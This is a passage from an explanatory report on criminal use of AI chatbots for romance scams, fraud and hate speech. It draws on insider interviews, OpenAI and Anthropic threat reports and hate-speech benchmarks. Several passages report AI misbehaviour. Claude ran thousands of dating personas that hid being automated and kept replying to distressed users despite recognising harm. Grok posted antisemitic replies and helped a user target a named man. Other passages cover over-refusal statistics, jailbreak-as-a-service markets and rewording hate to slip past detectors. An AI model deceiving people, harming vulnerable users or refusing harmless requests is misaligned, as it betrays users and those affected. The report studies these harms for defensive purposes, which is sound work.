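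These other costs limit how much a 90% saving on conversation can reduce a syndicate's total spending. If everyone in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied were paid the same, and AI cut the cost of the 87% who worked on the Hook and the Line by 90%, the wage bill would fall by 78%. If wages were half of all spending, total costs would fall by 39%. The actual saving on wages would probably be smaller, since the senior staff who remain are likely to be the best paid.

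## What criminals have been found doing with chatbots

Cheap automated conversation changes crime only if criminals use it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from people who worked in scam compounds and from AI companies, which can read what scammers typed into their chatbots.

### Who the insiders were

Gressel and colleagues found their 145 insiders through charities, networks of trafficking survivors and contacts they already had in the region. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers interviewed only people who were physically safe and well enough to take part. This excluded workers who were trapped in a compound, so the insiders may not be typical. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of them separately sorted a shared set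 of interviews into themes, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which makes the analysis fairly reliable.

The 87% figure for staff working on the Hook and the Line has a narrower basis, since it comes from a single division in Myanmar. Trafficking victims sketched the division's floor plans, and human resources staff confirmed how many people did each job. The team identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and one compound can house several companies. Low-level workers seem to do the Hook and the Line everywhere, but their share of the staff elsewhere could be quite different from 87%.

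The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. In the 34 interviews that followed, every insider reported daily use of ChatGPT, and thirty said operators reached it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Operators learned a standard copy-and-paste routine after weeks of training, so this was company practice. But some of the insiders may have worked in the same compound, so the 34 interviews may cover far fewer than 34 separate operations.

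### Everyday help and pilots

Gressel and colleagues called a use of AI routine if at least 75% of the 34 insiders (26 or more people) reported it, and emerging if fewer than 35% (11 or fewer) did.

Operators routinely used ChatGPT for three writing tasks. They had it rewrite rough messages to sound like, for example, an upper-class professional. They used it to translate messages, which let them approach people who spoke Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French or Italian. They also pasted in what the victim had written and asked for a reply. This last task is the most automated, because the model supplies the content as well as the wording, and the operator mainly decides whether to send the reply. Operators also routinely used face-swapping software for the short video calls that some victims want as proof.

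The pilots were meant to increase volume. Some teams had a model write many versions of the first "wrong number" text, and some managers handed out collections of instructions that had worked well. In other pilots, one operator used a model to answer several victims at once. These matter most for jobs, because they let a syndicate keep the same number of victims with fewer workers, or take on many more victims with the same staff. Polishing and translation improve each conversation, but a person still has to attend to it.

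At least one compound seems to have used chatbots on a much larger scale than a pilot. Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who chatted with more than 100 people a shift, smuggled out records of his work. Kinetz reports that they show he targeted about 50,000 people from at least 17 countries in a month while posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. That is roughly 1,700 people a day, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. The software, built mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, let scammers work in dozens of languages and let supervisors monitor the workers. The analytics company TRM Labs traced tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency to scammers who had bought such tools. That figure covers everything the buyers took in, so it doesn't show how much they made because of the software.

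Koorimannil's supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love, far less than the weeks or months that earlier insiders described. A drop in the cost of conversing with victims could explain the difference, because it would make quick, unselective scams more profitable, but one worker's instructions are not enough to establish a trend.

In all 145 insiders' accounts, people still handled the Sinker, the stage where the syndicate takes the victim's money. By the time a victim is ready to invest, the syndicate has spent weeks on the conversation, and one clumsy answer could waste that work. Replacing these people would put all of the income at risk and save little on payroll, because they are only part of the senior 13% of the division, which also includes the money launderers, technical staff and upper management.

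### WormGPT and its successors

The insiders named ChatGPT, an ordinary consumer product, although sellers had been offering chatbots made for criminals since 2023. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in June of that year. According to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, it ran on a free model from the research group EleutherAI and drew heavy press coverage within weeks. Its seller soon shut it down, blaming the attention.

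In *Malla*, short for "malicious LLM applications", Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 commercial services. They found another 198 projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people can post customised chatbots.

Hardly any of the sellers seem to have built their own model, and most had renamed somebody else's. Some used a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse, and others chose an "uncensored" open-weight model that rarely refuses anything. Two of the commercial services, BadGPT and XXXGPT, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Three other services stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available.

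Subscriptions cost up to $199 a month. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. That is very little compared with the billions that investment fraud takes each year, which suggests that few serious criminals were customers. It was still a lot of money for repackaging a free model, and Lin and colleagues call the revenue "staggering".

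The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, although the websites promised it automatically after payment. Other customers complained on forums that the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT had cheated them too.

Scam text wasn't the main selling point either. About 93% of the 212 products could write malicious code, while 42% could write phishing emails. Sellers may have seen little demand for phishing because an ordinary chatbot will write a polite, urgent email for anyone who makes the request sound innocent. Lin and colleagues report that the malicious projects on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular harmless ones. But many people try jailbroken chatbots out of curiosity, so these counts are weak evidence of crime.

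Criminals now mostly buy access to good general models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which sellers keep finding ways past a commercial model's refusals and charge customers to use the result. Another security company, ReliaQuest, found forum users losing interest in dedicated criminal models and turning to jailbroken mainstream models, uncensored open-weight ones and discounted premium accounts. Rapid7 also lists stolen accounts and hijacked API keys, and warns that many of the services are short-lived, deceptive or just public models sold at inflated prices.

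The Record reports that sellers have reused the WormGPT name for products built on Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could in principle cut off the Grok versions by revoking the sellers' API keys, but nobody can cut off a copy of Mixtral running on a criminal's own server that way.

These security companies sell protection against such threats, but university researchers reached a similar conclusion. Hughes and colleagues studied underground forums and found that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream, legitimate AI products. They also think "Dark AI" matters less for learning to hack than people claim, since newcomers to these forums want company and status as much as knowledge.

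Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a bot for romance scams on the messaging app Telegram. Anthropic found the bot, which had more than 10,000 monthly users, through a lead from an independent researcher. It offered several companies' models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. It used other models to improve profile pictures. The bot's messages were mainly in Chinese, but its features were meant for approaching people in the United States, Japan and Korea. In one exchange, a user asked it to compliment a potential victim.

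Nobody knows how many of the bot's 10,000 users ran a scam or took any money. They still had to pass each message to the victim themselves. The bot therefore worked like the copy-and-paste routine in the compounds, but for people who had no manager to teach it to them.

### The networks OpenAI closed

Outsiders can check the insiders' accounts against OpenAI's cases, which are based on what scammers typed rather than what they later remembered. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. According to OpenAI, most of them added AI to schemes they already ran, and most requests were for simple tasks such as translation. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

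One Cambodian network used translation more inventively, to fake group conversations. It texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups about investing, and one happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. A newcomer would see half a dozen people discussing their trades, including an expert, some confident investors and some nervous ones. The scammers had written all the parts in Chinese and translated the whole conversation in a single block. People normally find a group harder to doubt than a single stranger, and faking one this way took almost no extra effort.

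The most automated of OpenAI's cases is a fake dating service that the company calls Operation "Date Bait", described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). Social media advertisements offered young Indonesian men a high-end dating and escort service. They linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted and then sent him to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation and steered him to a dating platform with invented women.

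Once the victim trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to complete a series of paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit, each more expensive than the one before. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and they blocked the victim after he made it. They also had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount they expected to get at the end.

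This is close to the handover from junior to senior staff that Gressel and colleagues found, with a chatbot added at the start. The network tracked the performance of separate departments for finding leads, reception and supervision. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the main evidence is the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI couldn't check.

The same publication describes Operation "False Witness", which targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, and also posed as real lawyers and as the FBI's IC3. They promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then demanded a 15% fee before releasing it. The scammers talked to victims themselves, and here too their most common request to ChatGPT was translation, often into "American English" or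 the style of a lawyer. ChatGPT also made fake bar association cards, which a victim might find more convincing than a well-written message.

OpenAI judges that targeted advertising was a key driver of Date Bait, so AI text may not have been what brought the victims in. It also judges that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, however much AI it uses. It saw something similar in political propaganda, where some posts in an AI-written batch got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none, depending mainly on how popular the posting account was. This supports the view that scammers are limited more by their accounts and audiences than by their writing.

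OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, gives the fullest account of the Cambodian network that mixed fake romances with investment, gambling and police scams. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. It places the network in or around Poipet, a city near the Thai border. The scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. They wrote that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

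The network's paperwork is better evidence about automation than its scams are. Users had ChatGPT write job advertisements for "chatters" in Poipet, with flights, meals, accommodation and visas included. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. If chatbots were replacing typists, we would expect to see it early in a network with access to a leading model, but this one was still recruiting people to type. However, it is a single network, and the advertisements don't show whether it was growing or only replacing people who had left.

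### Three machines for every person

Claude wrote far more of the conversation in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

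The studio made its money by charging users to chat, so it didn't need to mention an investment or ask for a bank transfer. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app. To keep them interested, the software also generated fake likes and profile visits, and played recorded "video" when no real person was free.

Claude ran the personas without anyone approving its replies. The studio instructed it to follow a fixed series of conversational stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photos or video calls. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

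The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do. This helped convince users that the other profiles were real too. The studio paid the workers per message, call and follow. Even in their chats, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

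The studio sent a large number of messages, but only about as many as a mid-sized scam floor, which has to house, feed and guard its workers. A worker who talked to 30 people and sent each of them 50 messages a day would write 1,500 messages a day. At that invented rate, sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 112 people, fewer than half of the Hook and Line staff in the Myanmar division.

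Claude almost never refused. In *Cheap Date?*, the leading closed models generally stopped before asking for a bank transfer, but these personas never had to ask for one. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the charges or the false advertising. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

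### Whether this was an automated Line

The insiders, speaking in 2025 or earlier, knew of no fully automated Line. A case from April 2026 might show that things had changed since then.

It does show that a model can keep thousands of deceived strangers talking and paying without a person writing its messages. Unlike the volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment, these people hadn't agreed to chat every day, and continuing could cost them money.

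But the personas had an easier job than a romance-baiting scammer, who has to win enough trust to persuade someone to move their savings to an unfamiliar trading platform. Users only had to like a persona enough to buy more coins. The average user exchanged at most about 94 messages in the two weeks, or seven a day, and may have spread them over several personas. Anthropic's figures can't show whether any persona won as much trust as a scammer needs.

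The business model also avoids the problem of false positives. A romance-baiting syndicate tries to screen out people who would chat for weeks and never invest, but these people were the dating apps' customers. A lonely user who talked every night and never suspected anything brought in money from the first refill, so the studio had no reason to drop anyone or pass them on to a senior colleague. Software that can only hold a pleasant conversation can therefore be profitable on these apps, even if it is too weak or too risky for a scam that depends on one large payment.

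Anthropic calls the studio a cousin of the 2025 Telegram bot. In the eight months between the two cases, the documented use of Claude grew from writing lines for a scammer to paste into holding the entire conversation. A syndicate that wanted to automate its Line could now copy much of the method and would only need to add the handover.

### How much runs without a person

In most of these cases, a worker read the victim's message, asked a model for help and pasted in the answer. Software wrote to people unsupervised in the dating apps and in parts of Date Bait. In both, the operators lost very little from a bad reply. The receptionist only had to get a man to open Telegram, and more men were always clicking on the advertisement. When a single victim might pay thousands of dollars, a person handled the conversation. The amount at stake seems to be a better predictor of whether a person handled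 the conversation than the difficulty of the writing.

Forum discussions of fraud fit this pattern. *All the Pieces Matter!* found only eight references to AI in discussions of the two stages where criminals carry out a fraud and collect the money. The first reference came 18 months after ChatGPT's release for one stage and 27 months after for the other. In the preparation stage where most of the discussion of AI took place, posts about AI attracted no more interest than other posts. This suggests that forum users had come to see AI as an ordinary tool.

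Published cases can't show how common any of this is, because companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so the dating apps it describes are probably more automated than the usual scam. The reports could also understate automation, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only their own services. A syndicate that ran its whole Line on an open-weight model would appear in neither company's reports. The cases do show that by the spring of 2026, at least one business was running thousands of deceptive relationships by machine, while at least one scam network with access to ChatGPT was still advertising for chatters.

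## Whether AI makes hate speech worse in volume or harder to catch

People who spread hate speech want to reach an audience or frighten a target, so they don't need a reply or a payment. Cheap AI conversation can make an unprofitable scam profitable, but hateful posts already cost almost nothing to produce, since a short insult takes only a few seconds to type.

The main reason to think that AI adds little to hate speech is that people who want to post it in bulk already do, and they can simply paste the same insult over and over. The opposing argument is that an LLM can word each insult differently, which makes them harder to filter than copies. It can also write them in languages its user doesn't speak and tailor each one to its target.

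### Ten bots on a hateful forum

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Fortune (2022) describes the board as a hub for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism. He called the model GPT-4chan and had it reply to the board's users through one bot, then ten. In 24 hours the bots posted about 15,000 replies, more than 10% of all posts on the board that day, according to The Next Web. He then upgraded the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000.

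Many users worked out that the first bot wasn't a person, but most never noticed the other nine. The biggest clue was its many blank replies. Real users post these too, but usually with an image attached, and the bot couldn't post images. The Gradient reports that how often it posted also gave it away. On a mainstream network, an account that posted around the clock would be at least as easy to notice, and the platform could close it.

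A person writing one post a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so matching the bots' 15,000 posts would take about 31 people. That is a large increase in what one hostile person could post, but it matters much less on a board whose users had averaged about 105,000 posts a day over the three and a half years of Kilcher's training data. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes the bots as repeating the board's own language back to it.

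The harm also depends on who sees the posts. Kilcher's bots wrote more posts in a few days than journalists received in the anti-Semitic Twitter campaign of 2016, but the journalists, unlike the bots' readers, hadn't chosen to visit a hateful forum. The experiment shows that a program can produce the volume, but doesn't show that it can get the posts to the people they would hurt. Kilcher also put a copy of the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), so other people could have tried it elsewhere.

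### Grok's 16 hours

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on Musk's social network X, where it answers users in public. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler to the audience it already had there, and called itself "MechaHitler".

In an apology later that week, xAI blamed an update to the code around the language model, not the model itself. NDTV reports that the update was live for 16 hours. It had restored old instructions, and xAI ran experiments to find which ones caused the problem. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company identified three: to be blunt and unafraid to offend, to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

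A reply that matches the tone of an extremist post is likely to be extremist too. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said Grok had become "susceptible to existing X user posts". PolitiFact points to another change, an edit xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes pushed Grok in the same direction, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

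xAI started deleting the posts that day and announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. It froze Grok's account on the Tuesday and restored it on the Saturday, according to Dataconomy. Maginative quotes its promise that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system". A few days later, xAI had to correct the newer Grok 4 as well. In another statement quoted by Willison (2025), it explained that when people asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

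A few sentences of instructions removed whatever restraint a mainstream model had learned in training, and none of this required an organised campaign.

Grok also gave at least one user help with harassing a particular person. According to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, the user asked how to break into a named man's house, and Grok answered using the man's last 30 days of posts. Collecting facts about a target is slow work for harassers and spear phishers alike. This is only one case, but it is a better example of what AI could add to abuse than more insults on 4chan.

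### Which models will write it

Someone planning a campaign needs a model that writes hateful text reliably. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for positive, neutral and negative remarks about 34 identity groups. They made each request both plainly and inside two jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues used in the original HateBench study.

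OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and its open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote nothing hateful in 1,836 attempts each. GPT-4 also wrote no hateful texts, down from 321 in the original study, and GPT-3.5 wrote 455, down from 1,079. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,253. Only half of the requests asked for anything negative, so at least 335 of Mistral-7B's hateful texts were replies to neutral or friendly requests, although labelling errors may account for some of them.

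The jailbreaks behind the zeros were old and public, and OpenAI seems to have blocked them, so a newer one might still work. Mistral's result matters more in practice, because a hateful post takes so little skill to write that a campaigner loses almost nothing by choosing a small, free model over a better one that refuses.

Not every open-weight model is so compliant. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 of them. On a general set of harmful requests, a small DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 29.71% of the time, compared with 0.16% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements about different groups, several models produced harmful text less than 1% of the time. The highest rate for any group was 8.99%, from the Indian model Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities. These figures are for the models as released,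 before any user has retrained them to refuse less.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a harsher assessment, *The Safety Divide*, in December 2025. Its researchers gave ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. A request for Holocaust denial material produced harmful content 14% of the time, and none of the models refused a prompt based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 for overall safety, and Google's Gemma-3 scored 57. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 99 because it refused nearly everything.

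ADL's scores are a rough guide to hate speech. Some of the prompts were about weapons, and the software that checked for harmful content searched for words such as "racist" and "discriminate", which also appear in replies that condemn prejudice. ADL reviewed some of the context by hand but warns that it may have misclassified some responses. Misclassification may partly explain why GPT-5 scored 75 and the older GPT-4o scored 94, since GPT-5 more often discussed a stereotype instead of refusing.

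ADL also tested six popular chatbots with requests typical of ordinary users, in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. JNS lists the scores as 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. ADL gave more credit to models that rejected a hateful idea and explained why, so a low score can mean a weak rebuttal rather than a hateful answer. But ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that, given fairly simple requests, some models wrote video scripts blaming "Jewish-controlled central banks" for economic collapses.

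Models also refuse to write hate speech about some groups more often than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. They also refused more often when the target was Mexican than when the target was American, Canadian or French.

Swindle (2025) reports in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* that, according to watchdog groups, LLM programs have become common among people online who call for the genocide of Jews. But none of these tests measured what share of online hate AI writes.

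### What detectors catch

If campaigners can easily get a model to write hate speech, the next defence is the platform's detector. For HateBench, Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on text written by six LLMs. They generated 11,016 texts about the 34 groups and discarded the refusals, which left 7,838 samples. Human labellers judged 3,641 of these hateful and 4,197 harmless.

A detector can fail by missing hateful text or by flagging harmless text. Recall is the share of hateful texts that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

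F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector Shen and colleagues tested, TweetHate, caught about 2,940 hateful texts and missed about 700, a recall of 0.808. It also wrongly flagged about 360 harmless texts, which gave it a precision of 0.892. Its F1 scores were therefore about 0.848 for hateful text and 0.879 for harmless text, which Shen and colleagues averaged to get 0.864.

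| Detector | All LLM text | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
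| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Shen and colleagues warn that detectors work less well on text from newer LLMs. Their main example is Perspective, which scored 0.878 on GPT-3.5 text but 0.621 on GPT-4 text. They give two reasons for the drop. GPT-4's text was harder to read and used a wider vocabulary. It also contained more swearing, which appeared in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

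The swearing seems to explain nearly all of the fall in Perspective's score. Perspective correctly classed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts as harmless, but only 46% of GPT-4's. To score 0.621 with that many false alarms, it must have caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts. Its score therefore fell because it flagged more harmless text, not because GPT-4's hate speech was harder to catch. The jailbreaks probably caused much of the swearing, since Becker and colleagues also saw them produce replies that were foul-mouthed but not hateful. TweetHate's score hardly fell.

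The last column is more relevant to whether AI has made hate speech harder to catch. Seven of the eight detectors scored higher on GPT-4's text than on real people's posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and all eight scored higher on LLM text as a whole. Becker and colleagues also found much lower scores on human posts. The comparison is imperfect because other people had labelled the human posts, and a simple request for a remark about a group may produce blunter text than a real campaigner would write. But it doesn't support the idea that AI text is naturally harder to detect.

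The six models in HateBench are now very old, and Becker and colleagues' newer ones don't make up for that, because the OpenAI models wrote no hateful text for a detector to find. The newer detector results are modest. OpenAI's replacement for Moderation, omni-Moderation, scored 0.891 on the new texts, but another OpenAI model had labelled most of them, which may have raised the score. On the original texts, which people had labelled, omni-Moderation scored 0.838, just behind TweetHate's 0.844. These scores appear to be for hateful text alone, so TweetHate's 0.844 is best compared with its earlier 0.848.

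Both teams found that detectors perform much worse when someone is trying to avoid detection. Text the researchers altered for that purpose evaded the detectors in most attempts, and omni-Moderation was only slightly more robust than its predecessor. Detection is also weaker in other languages. Becker and colleagues cite tests in Southeast Asian languages that found persistent failures, especially with slang and implied hate.

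### Hostility without slurs

A campaigner can also avoid the words that detectors look for. Researchers call posts "soft hate" if they argue for excluding a group by appealing to shared values such as safety or tradition, without slurs or threats. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used LLMs to turn 4,745 openly hateful posts into soft-hate arguments with the same conclusion. They then made two vaguer versions of each, one that replaced the group's name with a coded reference and one that hid the hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

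On average, the 12 detectors and general models in the test flagged 76.8% of the original posts, 43.5% of the arguments, 32.9% of the coded versions and 21.2% of those with disclaimers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the last group, flagging 49.8%.

Some of the posts that detectors missed may not be hate speech. In a sample check, at least two of three trained annotators accepted 85% of the basic arguments as soft hate, but only 64% of the versions with disclaimers. The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

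They also gave three models the unstated premise of each argument, for example that the group harms the community. With the premise, one small Qwen model flagged 92.4% of the posts that had disclaimers, up from 23.0% without it. The researchers conclude that detectors fail because they don't reconstruct the reasoning. That may be right, but the premise is often the most hostile part of the argument, so supplying it tells the model much of the answer.

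People wrote soft hate long before LLMs, and annotators could tell the generated posts from real ones only 57.1% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. AI makes it faster to produce, turning a crude post into a polite argument in seconds, as many times as someone wants. This helps a campaign meant to persuade people more than one meant to frighten them, because removing the threats and slurs also removes much of the intimidation.

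### When filters silence the wrong people

Platforms could catch more of this material with stricter detectors, but critics say these also silence the groups they are supposed to protect, because people who belong to or defend a group use many of the same words as people who attack it. Su and colleagues found detection weakest for politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate, so a stricter filter would probably remove some of that debate too.

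Shen and colleagues tested which words most affected the decisions of the detectors Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. The word "gay" had the most influence on all three, and "lesbian" and "whites" also ranked high for each. A detector that relies on such words will tend to flag posts in which people describe themselves.

In Becker and colleagues' test on content about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. In one text that detectors wrongly flagged, the writer said they were glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when the researchers used the original study's thresholds, the scores above which a text counts as hate speech. Their own thresholds gave the best F1 score overall but worked very badly for this group. A platform that checks only its average accuracy could make the same mistake without noticing.

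False alarms are also a bigger problem on a real platform than in HateBench, where almost half of the texts were hateful. TweetHate wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the harmless texts. If 1% of 100,000 posts were hateful, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 810 of them and wrongly flag about 8,400 harmless posts. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since most harmless posts don't mention an identity group, but posts that do would make up much of the total.

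Detectors probably also wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and rude words that can be friendly in some dialects. There is indirect evidence for this in GPT-4's harmless texts, where some of the swearing was emphatic praise for a group. Perspective flagged more than half of those harmless texts.

Chatbots make similar errors when they refuse requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. A related Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether nine models would remove the hatred from hateful text, a task that a moderator or teacher might reasonably want done. Refusal rates reached 32.5% and were highest on the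 set of posts that named the most identity groups.

Models refused much less often to write counter-speech, which answers hateful posts with arguments or support. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), only one model ever refused, at most 0.9% of the time and mainly when the hateful post contained sexist slurs. The refusal rate doesn't show whether a platform's detector would let the reply through, especially if the reply quoted the hateful post.

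A model doesn't have to refuse harmless requests to block hateful ones. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless requests in the general test and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful ones, while the best Qwen model kept both rates below 1%. A single detector has a more direct trade-off, because lowering its threshold to catch more hate always flags at least as many harmless posts as before. A platform would face this trade-off most with Su and colleagues' soft hate, because catching it means judging an argument's conclusion when none of its words break the rules.

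## How the prevalence of AI-written scams and hate speech can be measured

Nobody can count AI-written scams or hateful posts directly, because no company or police force sees the whole process. An AI company knows what its model wrote, but usually not whether the user sent it to anyone. An email service or social network sees the message arrive, but not how the sender wrote it. Victims see even less, and the police hear only from victims who report. If a scammer runs an open-weight model on their own computer, they may be the only person who knows that AI wrote the messages.

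Researchers also have to decide whether to count messages that ChatGPT only translated or polished, or just those it wrote from scratch. AI's measured share also depends on whether they count messages, senders or money lost. Suppose one spammer uses an LLM to send 9,000 different emails, while nine others write their own and send 1,000 each. AI wrote half of the emails, but only a tenth of the spammers used it. If only the other nine made any money, none of the losses came from AI-written emails.

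### Half of spam, a seventh of payment fraud

The best measurement so far covers email. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had identified as malicious or unsolicited. The emails dated from February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, to April 2025.

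The researchers ran three AI-text detectors on the collection. They assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT, so they treated any flagged email from that period as a false positive. They also had LLMs write a varied set of malicious emails to check how much AI text the detectors caught.

All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, the team estimated that by April 2025 LLMs were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC). In BEC, a criminal typically writes to a senior employee, such as a finance chief, to ask for a wire transfer.

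Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) links the gap to the precision that BEC requires. A spammer who sends millions of emails gains a lot from automatic rewording, while someone impersonating one company's chief executive may need only a few careful sentences. Part of the gap could also come from the detectors, which generally do worse on short texts. If BEC emails are usually shorter than spam, the detectors would miss more of the BEC emails that AI wrote.

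The AI emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but they conveyed about the same urgency. Some of the spam seemed to be reworded versions of a single message, which Barracuda compares to the way marketers test different wordings. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Many of the emails counted in the 51% may therefore use existing scams with better-written text.

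Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* applies the 51% figure to "all malicious and spam emails", although the rate for business email compromise (BEC) was much lower. The figure also doesn't measure the AI share of scams, because spam includes unwanted advertising as well as fraud.

The emails came from the detection systems of one company, Barracuda, and most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The collection included only emails that those systems had recognised as bad, so if AI helps emails get past filters, the study missed the most successful ones and its estimates are too low. Rewording could instead make the estimates too high, because a study that deletes exact copies would count one human-written email sent 10,000 times as a single email, but would count 10,000 AI rewordings separately.

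*SoK* (2025), a review of research on LLM phishing, reports that another security company, KnowBe4, found that 82% of phishing emails involved LLMs. This figure could differ from 51% or 14% because the companies have different customers and counted different kinds of email. But Hao and colleagues' estimates deserve more weight, since the team tested its detectors on emails from before ChatGPT.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

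The share of messages that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. A detector flags some human messages by mistake, at its false positive rate, and catches only some of the AI messages, at its true positive rate. The flagged share combines the two:

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

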